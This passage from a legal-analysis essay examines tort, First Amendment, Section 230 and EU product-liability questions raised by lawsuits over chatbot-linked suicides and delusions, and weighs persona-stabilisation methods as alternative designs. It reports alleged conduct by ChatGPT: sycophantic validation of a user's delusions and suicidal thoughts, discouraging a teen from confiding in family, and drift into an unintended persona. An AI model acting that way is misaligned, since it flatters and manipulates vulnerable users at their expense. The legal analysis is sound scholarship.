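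A later AEI article argues that the First Amendment would defeat most tort claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement to violence. That probably goes too far for claims like Garcia's. A court can decide whether a company should have checked ages or added a reporting button without judging any message, and the Constitution has never protected all speech from liability. Defamation is the standard example, and courts have begun to apply defamation law to AI. A Georgia court did so in *Walters v. OpenAI*, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to have a similar case dismissed. Neither case establishes how much protection a fictional character's encouragement would receive.

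Conway did not have to consider how persona methods complicate the argument over whether a model's output is speech. If a developer writes a detailed constitution for a character and trains the model to follow it closely, the character's words look more like the result of human choices about expression. Better stabilization might therefore strengthen the developer's claim that the output is speech, but the plaintiff can also use the constitution as clearer evidence of the design. A court that required a developer to make its fictional lovers less devoted would be regulating the content of fiction. Requiring the model to leave the role when a user appears suicidal interferes with the story much less, so that requirement has a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

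Because *Garcia* settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's decision. The First Amendment dispute continues in other cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on one in Florida, where a shooting victim's widow argues that OpenAI cannot rely on the First Amendment.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a social network when a user posts a defamatory comment. Character Technologies did not rely on it in *Garcia*, so Conway did not rule on it. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) took the defence's absence as a kind of admission that it probably would not work for chatbots.

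The best argument for applying it to role-play is that users help write the characters. If a user invents a possessive lover and the model plays one, the company can say that the user supplied the harmful idea. Garcia anticipated this argument by alleging in the complaint that custom characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

A ruling on AI-written advertisements supports her view. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes *Bouck v. Meta*, in which victims of an investment fraud alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text in the scammers' ads. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had provided the inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*,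 whose plaintiffs had alleged only that Meta's algorithms spread the scammers' ads. Applied to Character.AI, this reasoning would protect a company that merely displayed a character description written by a user, but probably not one whose model wrote the replies.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost. In June, the judge held that if Meta had helped to create the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the state-law claims. Goldman observes that the plaintiffs lost because of the same argument that had got them past Section 230.

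Chatbot plaintiffs face a similar risk with the First Amendment. They argue that the company created the harmful words, so Section 230 does not protect it, and that nobody at the company chose to express those words, so the First Amendment does not protect it either. These arguments can be consistent, because a company can build a machine that writes text without choosing its message. But the second argument becomes harder to maintain the more closely the developer controls the character.

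## The ChatGPT injury cases: applying the risk-utility test

*Garcia* ended before anyone had weighed Character.AI's design against a safer one. The lawsuits over ChatGPT may reach that comparison, because there are dozens of them and a settlement with one family would not stop the rest. They also concern a general assistant, so OpenAI can't easily argue that its customers had paid for it to play other characters.

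### The coordinated proceeding and the federal case

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), they allege that GPT-4o made Adam dependent on it over months of conversation, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits followed in November. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs in those suits accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

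California lets one judge manage similar lawsuits from different counties. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination of 12 cases under the number JCCP 5431 and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. Coordination spares the parties from arguing the same motions and questioning the same witnesses repeatedly, but each plaintiff must still prove what caused their own injury.

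The group has grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported four new private suits in October that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join it. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reported 33 coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman as of 1 December. No ruling found as of December decides whether GPT-4o was defective.

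*Lyons v. OpenAI* is a separate case in federal court. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after hundreds of hours of conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him. His estate brought *Lyons*. The executor of his mother's estate sued in state court, and that case is part of the coordinated group. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the two cases overlapped.

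Seeborg refused in April 2026. As Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* explains, he thought that a finding about how GPT-4o contributed to the mother's death would not necessarily establish how it contributed to the son's suicide. He did not rule on the merits of either claim. Hagens Berman, which represents Soelberg's estate, lists the case as active and now before Judge William Orrick.

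### The designs the plaintiffs call defective

The first eight state cases all concern GPT-4o. In a memorandum filed with their request for coordination, the plaintiffs blame a shared set of features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, sycophancy, constant prompts to continue, and round-the-clock availability.

The Raines asked the court to order age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and refusals that a user cannot talk the model out of. They later alleged that in 2024 OpenAI changed its written rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, replacing an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one not to quit the conversation. If they can prove this, they have a claim about the character OpenAI intended, and the replies can be explained without assuming that the model drifted from that character.

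Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur, survived. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes, and in May 2025 he asked it to explain pi and got an ordinary answer. When he remarked that current methods seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called the thought incredibly insightful. Over the following weeks it helped him develop a mathematical theory, named it, and told him it could break the encryption that protects global payments. He wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police.

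Brooks spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days. He had doubts throughout and asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. When he said his brother thought he was manic, it replied that he was experiencing "expansion, not collapse".

Brooks's lawyers name three design defects: conflicting instructions to the model, no automatic way to end a harmful conversation, and features meant to keep users engaged. Their proposed alternatives are mostly things OpenAI already does elsewhere. For example, ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, so they argue it could also have refused to reinforce a delusion, sent Brooks to a source of help or flagged his messages for human review. OpenAI also had classifiers, small programs that label text, for detecting this kind of behaviour. Steven Adler, an independent investigator, ran them on more than 200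 of ChatGPT's messages in one of Brooks's conversations. The classifiers flagged 83% of these messages for over-validation and 86% for unwavering agreement.

The complaint gives no figures for ordinary conversations, so those percentages may be less damaging than they look. If the classifiers flag half of all friendly replies, they would be a poor trigger for shutting a conversation down. The copyright comparison is also weaker than it seems, because a program can check a lyric against a known text, but to detect delusion it has to tell a mistaken amateur from an ill one.

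Brooks doesn't mention activation capping, persona vectors or character training in his factual account or his design-defect claim. The alternatives reported from the *Raine* and *Shamblin* suits don't include them either. This is unsurprising, since all three suits date from 2025 and the capping paper appeared in January 2026. Brooks's lawyers come closest when they say that OpenAI rushed the Model Spec and changed the training rewards in a way that encouraged flattery. An expert could develop either criticism into an argument for better character training without amending much.

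### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI's first defence is that strict product liability does not apply. In its filings in the coordinated cases, it calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Conway's ruling on the same question in *Garcia* does not bind a California judge, but the negligence claims would survive even if strict liability did not apply.

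OpenAI also disputes causation. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it said that Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. The last argument seems the weakest, because teenagers predictably ignore terms of use. The figure of 100 supports OpenAI's claim that it took precautions, but also suggests that repeated messages about getting help did not work.

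Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in the Florida shooting case, OpenAI argued it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument applies poorly to the Brooks and Raine cases, because the plaintiffs in both allege that the user told ChatGPT about the danger repeatedly and in plain words.

National Law Review raises another difficulty for the plaintiffs. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another. A plaintiff who cannot trace a harmful reply to specific programming may struggle to describe the design that would have prevented it. Persona methods partly answer this objection. Lu and colleagues could not explain individual words either, but they could measure how often the cap prevented harmful replies, and courts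 accept such evidence about drugs whose chemistry nobody fully understands.

Some of OpenAI's own statements will help the plaintiffs. When Brooks reported his experience, a support agent replied that it "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement".

### Three ways to test a design

Fifteen years after *The T. J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand gave negligence law its best-known formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man responsible for it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

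B < P × L

Under this formula, an owner should take any precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. A court applies the formula to one precaution at a time, comparing the cost of adding each one with the harm that one would prevent.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, applied a similar idea to products in section 2(b) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under it, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff has to prove both parts, which can be hard. In *Dixon*, the claim about the table-saw brake failed for lack of such evidence.

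Most of the ChatGPT injury suits are in California, which does it differently. The leading case is *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which falling lumber injured the operator of a loader working on a slope. The state's Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, which California lawyers usually call risk-benefit, the jury weighs how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had.

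The risk-utility test in *Barker* also shifts the burden of proof. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Any gap in the research on persona methods, such as the missing test of capping on distressed users, could therefore hurt OpenAI rather than the plaintiff, who would need that evidence under the Restatement. OpenAI would have to persuade a jury that leaving the method out was sensible, even though it, unlike the plaintiff, could have run the experiment.

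Brooks pleads both tests. The consumer expectations test suits him well because it requires no alternative design. He alleges that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a trusted confidant and then encourage someone through a mental health crisis. OpenAI can reply with *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which the same court reserved this test for cases where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. Arguably, experts are needed to decide how a language model should answer a man who may be psychotic. But people need no expertise to expect that an assistant will eventually tell the truth to a user who asks for it 50 times. If the judge lets the jury use this test, persona stabilization may hardly come up.

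Negligence claims closely follow Hand's formula, and the plaintiff carries the burden of proof throughout. Brooks has a further problem with negligence because his injuries were financial, reputational and emotional, not physical.

### A worked comparison

Putting numbers into the formula shows which facts matter most. Every number in this comparison is invented except the 60%, which comes from the jailbreak tests on Qwen and Llama.

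Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and each year one user in a million is seriously injured because the model has drifted. If the average loss is $5 million, the expected loss from those 100 injuries is $500 million a year. Suppose also that building, testing and running activation capping costs $50 million a year.

If capping prevents 60% of the injuries, it averts 60 injuries and $300 million of harm. The burden is $50 million, so a developer that leaves out the cap is negligent under Hand's formula. But if the reduction among distressed users is only 10%, the cap averts $50 million of harm, which equals the burden. At 5%, it averts $25 million, half the burden.

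The comparison must also include what users lose. Suppose 10 million people rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and a flatter manner makes it worth $20 a year less to each of them. That adds $200 million a year to the burden.

| Assumption | Injuries averted | Harm averted | Burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% reduction, no support lost | 60 | $300 million | $50 million | Capping required |
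| 10% reduction, no support lost | 10 | $50 million | $50 million | Even |
| 5% reduction, no support lost | 5 | $25 million | $50 million | Not required |
| 60% reduction, support lost | 60 | $300 million | $250 million | Required, narrowly |
| 30% reduction, support lost | 30 | $150 million | $250 million | Not required |
| 60% reduction, injuries a tenth as common | 6 | $30 million | $50 million | Not required |

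Losing a chatbot's support could be worse than an inconvenience, since some people may be alive because a warm one kept them talking through a bad night. If a colder chatbot led to 12 more serious injuries a year, the burden would rise from $200 million to $310 million, and the cap would fail the test even with its full 60% effect. The few capped replies that Lu and colleagues published were still comforting, which is weak evidence that the loss would be small.

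A court would most like to know the injury rate. Brooks's lawyers cite an October 2025 report in which OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. This figure measures how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, most of whom would have been in danger without it. But the group is so large that even a low injury rate would matter. If drift seriously injured one in 10,000 of those 1.2 million people, there would be 120 injuries, slightly more than the invented total of 100.

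Jurors in California hear a list of factors and weigh them as they see fit, rather than filling in a table like this. Many would object to weighing a teenager's life against the mild disappointment of millions. The arithmetic is more useful to the experts, who need to know where a small change in the evidence would reverse their conclusion. On these numbers, the conclusion reverses somewhere between a 10% and a 50% reduction, depending on how much support users lose. Published research does not yet show whether the true reduction is above or below that point.

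### Cheaper alternatives

A developer would consider capping alongside simpler precautions, and the more injuries those prevent, the stronger the evidence for capping has to be. Suppose the developer first adds a system that detects a crisis and routes the user to a safer response. It costs $20 million a year and prevents 40 of the 100 injuries, leaving 60 that capping could prevent. If capping reduced those by 60%, it would prevent 36 injuries and avoid $180 million in harm, which would still justify the cost of capping. A 10% reduction would prevent only six injuries and avoid $30 million in harm, which would no longer justify it.

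Crisis routing suits cases like *Raine*, where the user allegedly wrote about suicide openly and often. A developer can add it without access to activations, and it doesn't affect most conversations. The system's response matters more than detection. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, another automatic message would have added little, and a plaintiff would do better to propose a human reviewer or an alert to a parent.

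Routing would probably have missed Brooks, who was excited about mathematics and gave no sign of wanting to die. To catch a case like his, it would need to detect grandiose beliefs, sleeplessness and a worried brother, and also distinguish the user from an enthusiastic amateur. A persona method has an advantage here because it acts on how the model is behaving and doesn't have to diagnose the user.

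Ending the conversation is a blunter measure. Brooks's lawyers call OpenAI's failure to do so a defect, and the Lebanese family whose case The San Francisco Focal describes makes the same complaint about ChatGPT's conversations with their 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib. A firm stop might have helped Brooks, who was caught up in a false theory. But a suicidal teenager at night might feel abandoned by the only listener he had, so a cautious developer would connect him with someone before closing the chat.

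A limit on session length requires no judgement about content. Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day over three weeks. A limit of one two-hour session a day would have cut his total from 300 hours to 42 and left him time to sleep and talk to his family. It would also irritate programmers who work in long sessions, and a determined user could move to another chatbot. A new session might not be a fresh start either, because GPT-4o's memory carried details from earlier conversations into later ones. Brooks blames that memory for reinforcing his beliefs. Turning memory off for users who show signs of delusion might achieve more than limiting their sessions.

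Courts can also order a simpler remedy than changing the model, such as suspending a user's account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her. The order was temporary and concerned a person already known to be dangerous, so this remedy offers little to people whom nobody has reported.

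A plaintiff's lawyer in the suicide cases has little reason to lead with activation capping, because crisis routing is easier to explain, cheaper and closer to what OpenAI already had. In the delusion cases, the simple alternatives work less well, and a persona method would add more.

Developers take a risk if they adopt any of these measures carelessly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, under which someone who takes on a protective task must perform it with reasonable care. A developer that advertised a stabilized persona and then set the cap badly could face the same claim, even if no law required a cap.

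### Drift or default?

A plaintiff who blames the absence of a persona method has to show that the harmful replies came from drift. But Brooks himself says that OpenAI's updates between 2023 and May 2025 made ChatGPT "ever affirming". If he is right, the flattery was part of the default persona rather than a result of drift.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, acknowledged within days that the model had become "noticeably more sycophantic", and rolled the update back. It explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. Training on such a reward changes the model's weights, so the flattery reaches every user from the first message.

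The admission is of limited use in these cases because neither Adam Raine nor Brooks was using the withdrawn version when he came to harm. The update came out on 25 April, two weeks after Raine died, and Brooks asked about pi in May, after the rollback. The plaintiffs need to show that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic before the update and after the rollback, and OpenAI's account of one bad week does not prove that. Brooks's lawyers say only that the "purported rollback" did not stop what happened to him.

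Activation capping would do little about a model that flatters by default, and might make the flattery worse. If the default answers used to compute the Assistant Axis are flattering, flattery is part of what the axis measures as Assistant-like, so capping would help keep the model flattering. Character training that uses the flawed reward would have the same problem. A plaintiff with this kind of case should propose an alternative that targets flattery directly, such as a different reward, screening of the preference data, or a limit along the persona vector for sycophancy. Those are also persona methods, but the capping results would not be evidence for them.

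Other facts suggest drift. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. Brooks's lawyers also infer from a document published with GPT-5 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which it scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but tested GPT-5 with whole conversations. If a model passes every single-question test but fails after months of conversation, its behaviour has changed over that time. Loss of the Assistant persona would explain the change, but so would safety training that used only short examples.

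The *Habib* allegations describe drift more clearly than any of the earlier cases. Mathias used ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions until he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. His family alleges that it then became a philosophy mentor, made dark statements about existence unprompted, and later described the philosopher Seneca as dying in "classic Stoic fashion". An assistant that becomes a Stoic mentor has moved away from its intended character in just the way the axis is meant to measure. Mathias died in April 2026, so his family, unlike the Raines, can point to a capping method published before his death.

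An expert could separate the two explanations by sending the message that drew a harmful reply to the same model in a new conversation with memory off. If the reply is just as bad, the default persona is at fault. If it is much better, something in the history changed the model's behaviour, and the expert can restore the history and switch on a cap to see whether the better reply returns. Only OpenAI has access to GPT-4o's activations, so the plaintiffs would have to obtain the model, or the results, through the court.

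### Would a different reply have changed the outcome?

Even a plaintiff who proves that the replies would have been different must still prove that different replies would have prevented the injury. Brooks has better evidence of this than most plaintiffs. He described his discoveries to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that the chance they were real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Stunned, he asked for more opinions and stopped believing in the discoveries. Gemini's answer seems to have persuaded him where his brother had failed. If ChatGPT had given that answer to the first of his 50 requests, he might well have stopped before he wrote to anyone.

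OpenAI would point out that Brooks was already doubtful and frightened when he turned to Gemini, and that a man who has ignored his family may also ignore a chatbot that stops agreeing with him. The complaint does little to help him on causation. Its paragraph on that issue refers to the loss of "her job and apartment", which seems to be left over from another plaintiff's papers.

Gemini's answer is also a poor basis for comparing designs, because Gemini saw a short description and not three weeks of mutually enthusiastic conversation. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London made a fairer comparison in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, a 2026 preprint. They gave five models the same increasingly delusional conversation, with different amounts of earlier history, and had people rate the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get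 worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did well and intervened more firmly when they had more history.

This is some of the best available evidence that a safer general-purpose assistant is feasible. It shows that a model does not have to go along with a user's delusions in a long conversation, and one of the two better models came from OpenAI. California courts generally admit evidence of a manufacturer's later improvements in strict liability cases, though not to prove negligence. The complaints of coldness reported in *INTIMA* suggest that the improvement may have made the assistant less warm.

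The preprint does not show which technique made the safer models safer. They differ from GPT-4o in their training data, rewards, written rules and much else, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the difference in safety comes from work on the persona. Under *Barker* that may not matter, since a plaintiff can point to the rival model's behaviour and leave OpenAI to explain why it could not match it. A jury could find GPT-4o defective on that basis without hearing about activation capping, and the verdict would press other developers to make their models behave as safely, by whatever method they chose.

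## The state of the art defence in the United States and the European Union

A safer chatbot released in late 2025 doesn't prove that anyone could have built one in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. OpenAI can argue that the plaintiffs are judging an old product by new knowledge. Lawyers call this the state of the art defence. It looks strong against a claim that OpenAI should have used activation capping along the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues published in January 2026. Its success depends on how a jurisdiction defines "state of the art" and which date the court uses to assess it.

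### Three meanings of "state of the art"

"State of the art" can mean common industry practice, the best technology available for use, or the limit of scientific knowledge. A developer in 2026 that trained its model's character but did not cap the model's activations would match common practice, because no developer is publicly known to cap activations in a commercial chatbot. The same developer could fall short of the best available technology if a court considered capping ready for use. If the standard is the limit of scientific knowledge, the court asks whether anyone could have discovered the danger, so the lack of a remedy may not matter.

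California courts treat an industry's common practice only as evidence. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), William Kim lost control of a 2005 pickup truck on a wet mountain road. He argued that the truck should have come with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a vehicle starts to skid. Toyota told the jury that its competitors did not fit the system to their pickups as standard equipment, and Toyota won. The California Supreme Court held that a jury may hear such evidence when it bears on a design's risks and benefits, but that following custom is not a defence in itself. OpenAI could therefore tell a California jury that nobody caps commercial chatbots, but the jury could still find the design defective.

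Nebraska makes the state of the art a full defence to claims of negligent or defective design. Its statute defines the term as "the best technology reasonably available at the time", but also refers to what is "generally recognized and prevailing" in the industry. If a plaintiff argued that capping was the best technology reasonably available, a developer that had not used it would respond that it was not prevailing in the industry.

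Missouri's statute gives the maker a complete defence if it proves that the danger was unknown and that nobody could reasonably have discovered it when the product went on sale. The defence applies only to strict liability claims for failure to warn, so a developer sued there over a chatbot's design could not use it.

*Boatland of Houston v. Bailey*, which the Texas Supreme Court decided in 1980, may be the closest case to a claim about capping. Samuel Bailey died in May 1973 after his fishing boat hit a tree stump, threw him into the water and circled back into him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the engine when the driver falls out. An inventor testified that he had started work on such a switch in November 1972. The court held that the jury could consider whether the switch was available when the boat was sold, taking account of scientific knowledge,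 cost and practicality, and it restored the judgment for the seller. Even a simple device may therefore be too new to count as available if somebody is still developing it.

### What researchers knew before each injury

Researchers and companies knew about persona drift well before they had a way to cap it. In February 2023, Microsoft acknowledged that its new Bing chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, could give replies outside its "designed tone" in sessions of 15 or more questions. It soon limited each chat to five turns. A year later, three months before GPT-4o came out, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li et al., 2024) reported significant drift from a model's instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

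*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* traces the techniques behind capping to 2020, when researchers used a separate classifier to guide changes to a model's activations. In August 2023, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* introduced a simpler method. Like the later persona vectors, it subtracts one set of activations from another, but it needs only two prompts with opposite qualities, such as love and hate. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) lists several refinements, including one from 2025 that steers the model only in chosen contexts. A plaintiff's expert could present capping as a small extension of these methods.

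The defence expert could answer from the same literature. In May 2025, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* summarised earlier findings that steering was often unreliable and sometimes counterproductive. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a vector that worked on some inputs had the opposite effect on others. A developer that had read these earlier studies in the spring of 2025 had good reason not to steer a product with hundreds of millions of users.

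Training-based methods were in commercial use much earlier. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. In June 2024, Anthropic said it had added character training to Claude 3, which was already on sale.

| Date | Research and practice | Chatbots and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft limits the length of Bing chats | |
| August 2023 | Simple activation steering | |
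| February 2024 | Li and colleagues measure drift | Sewell Setzer dies |
| May–June 2024 | OpenAI's Model Spec; Anthropic describes character training | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | | Adam Raine dies; OpenAI withdraws a sycophantic update |
| May 2025 | Review of steering's unreliability | Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion |
| July 2025 | Persona vectors | Zane Shamblin dies |
| August 2025 | | Stein-Erik Soelberg kills his mother and himself |
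| January 2026 | Assistant Axis and activation capping | |
| April 2026 | | Mathias Habib dies |
| May 2026 | Ding and colleagues measure drift in 23 models | |

Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025) reports that Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024 until the day he died, 11 April 2025. The capping paper appeared nine months later. OpenAI can also argue that capping came too late in the Brooks, Shamblin and Soelberg cases, and Character Technologies could have argued the same in *Garcia*. Persona vectors were published after the events in Raine, Brooks and Shamblin, and only days before the Soelberg killings.

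None of the ChatGPT defendants can claim that character training was beyond the state of the art. A plaintiff who argues that OpenAI trained the wrong character, or rewarded flattery, is criticising something OpenAI was already doing when it released GPT-4o.

The *Habib* case is harder for OpenAI because Mathias died about three months after the capping paper appeared. His family could argue that a company with OpenAI's resources had time to test the method. I expect most courts to find three months too short to move capping from two open models into a product of this scale.

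That answer will be harder to give for later injuries. A developer also can't assume that its model is exempt from drift, because Ding and colleagues reported in May 2026 that neither a model's family nor its reasoning ability predicts how far it will drift.

Under negligence law, a company must act on what it knows privately as well as on what has been published. OpenAI's researchers published their work on persona features in June 2025, so they ran the experiments earlier. Plaintiffs will want to know how much earlier, and what else the company had learned by then.

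### A product that stays under its maker's control

Most state of the art rules assess the state of the art at the date of sale. In New Jersey, for example, the test is whether a practical and feasible alternative existed when the product "left the control of the manufacturer". That date is easy to identify for a saw but harder for ChatGPT, which runs on computers that OpenAI controls. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for every user at once, as it did when it withdrew the April 2025 update within days.

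A plaintiff can therefore argue for a date later than the launch, such as the last update before the injury or even the day of the conversation. OpenAI can reply that each model version is a separate product with its own release date, and that no company can redesign its product whenever a new paper appears. The last significant update seems the fairest date, because the developer was then deciding how the model should behave. No chatbot ruling found as of December 2026 settles which date applies.

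The choice of date matters little for capping, because even the latest possible date, the day of the injury, comes before January 2026 in every case described here except *Habib*. It matters more for the training methods and for simpler precautions, many of which developers improved while GPT-4o was in use.

American law also imposes some duties after a sale. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* requires a seller to warn of a danger it learns about later if a reasonable seller would do so. The court considers whether the risk is substantial, whether the seller can identify and reach the people in danger, whether they are likely to be unaware of the risk, and whether it justifies the burden of warning them. Chatbot developers can easily identify and reach their users, since they can display a message during a conversation. Iowa gives manufacturers a full state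 of the art defence but still requires them to warn of dangers they discover later.

A duty to repair is less common. The Restatement generally imposes no duty to recall a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller starts one and carries it out carelessly. California's standard jury instructions go further and include a negligence claim for failing to recall or retrofit a product that the maker has learned is dangerous. Courts hesitate to require recalls partly because tracing millions of products is expensive. A chatbot developer faces almost none of that cost, but still has to test the change and deal with users who preferred the old version.

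Updates can also create new faults. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a system with six specified personas that its developers moved to a new software environment. Before any user had talked to the system, three of the six disappeared and three unspecified personas, apparently written by an AI coding assistant, took their place. A developer that relies on an early test of its persona would have no good defence for such a fault.

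### Later safety improvements as evidence

When a company improves a product after an accident, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the injured person from using the improvement to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Lawmakers did not want to discourage companies from making repairs. The judge may still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes this.

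California's rule against admitting evidence of later safety improvements covers negligence but not strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff blamed an accident on a vehicle's aluminium gearbox. The maker later switched to stronger iron, and the state's Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change. It reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a dangerous part in place just to keep one improvement out of evidence.

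Plaintiffs in the coordinated state proceeding over ChatGPT could therefore use the firmer behaviour of GPT-5.2 to support their strict liability claims. But in *Lyons*, which is in federal court, Soelberg's estate could generally use it only if OpenAI denied that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI would be better off conceding feasibility in that case and contesting the claims on other grounds.

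Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 only to the defendant's own measures. If Anthropic capped Claude next year, a plaintiff suing OpenAI could offer that as evidence, though the judge might find it irrelevant to an injury in 2025. Courts have also often admitted a company's own tests and reports from after an accident, because studying a danger does not by itself reduce it.

### The new European directive

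European law will soon leave less room to dispute whether software is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains, but the EU corrected it in May. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Both directives impose strict liability.

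The European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers software, and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, remove most doubt that this includes chatbots. Software is a product even when users reach it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A free chatbot is covered if a company supplies it as part of its business. If an update substantially modifies a product, the modified version counts as reaching the market on the date of the update, so a chatbot launched in 2024 could come under the new rules after a large enough change.

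Information, however, is not a product. In the *KRONE-Verlag* case, a reader was harmed after following inaccurate health advice in a newspaper, and the EU's Court of Justice held that product liability covered the printed paper but not the advice. According to Verfassungsblog, it is uncertain whether a chatbot's replies are information of this kind or part of how the product works. Developers will still cite *KRONE-Verlag*, but the second view seems to fit persona drift better, because the complaint is about how the software behaves over a whole conversation rather than one mistaken fact.

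The directive compensates death, personal injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health", whereas American negligence law seldom covers purely emotional harm. A person whose chatbot conversations led to a diagnosed psychotic episode could claim for treatment and lost income. Financial loss or a damaged reputation alone would not be enough, so someone in Brooks's position would need medical evidence of an illness.

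A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to learn after release. The recitals add that a warning can't make a defective product safe, and that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harmful behaviour. Claimants don't have to propose a reasonable alternative design. They could still use capping to show what safety the public can expect, but neither a better product on the market nor a later update is enough to prove a defect.

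### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the manufacturer may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying material it already has. That could include a summary of its persona tests, but probably not a new experiment in which it replays the claimant's conversations with a cap applied.

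The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but presumptions can help. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. A court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

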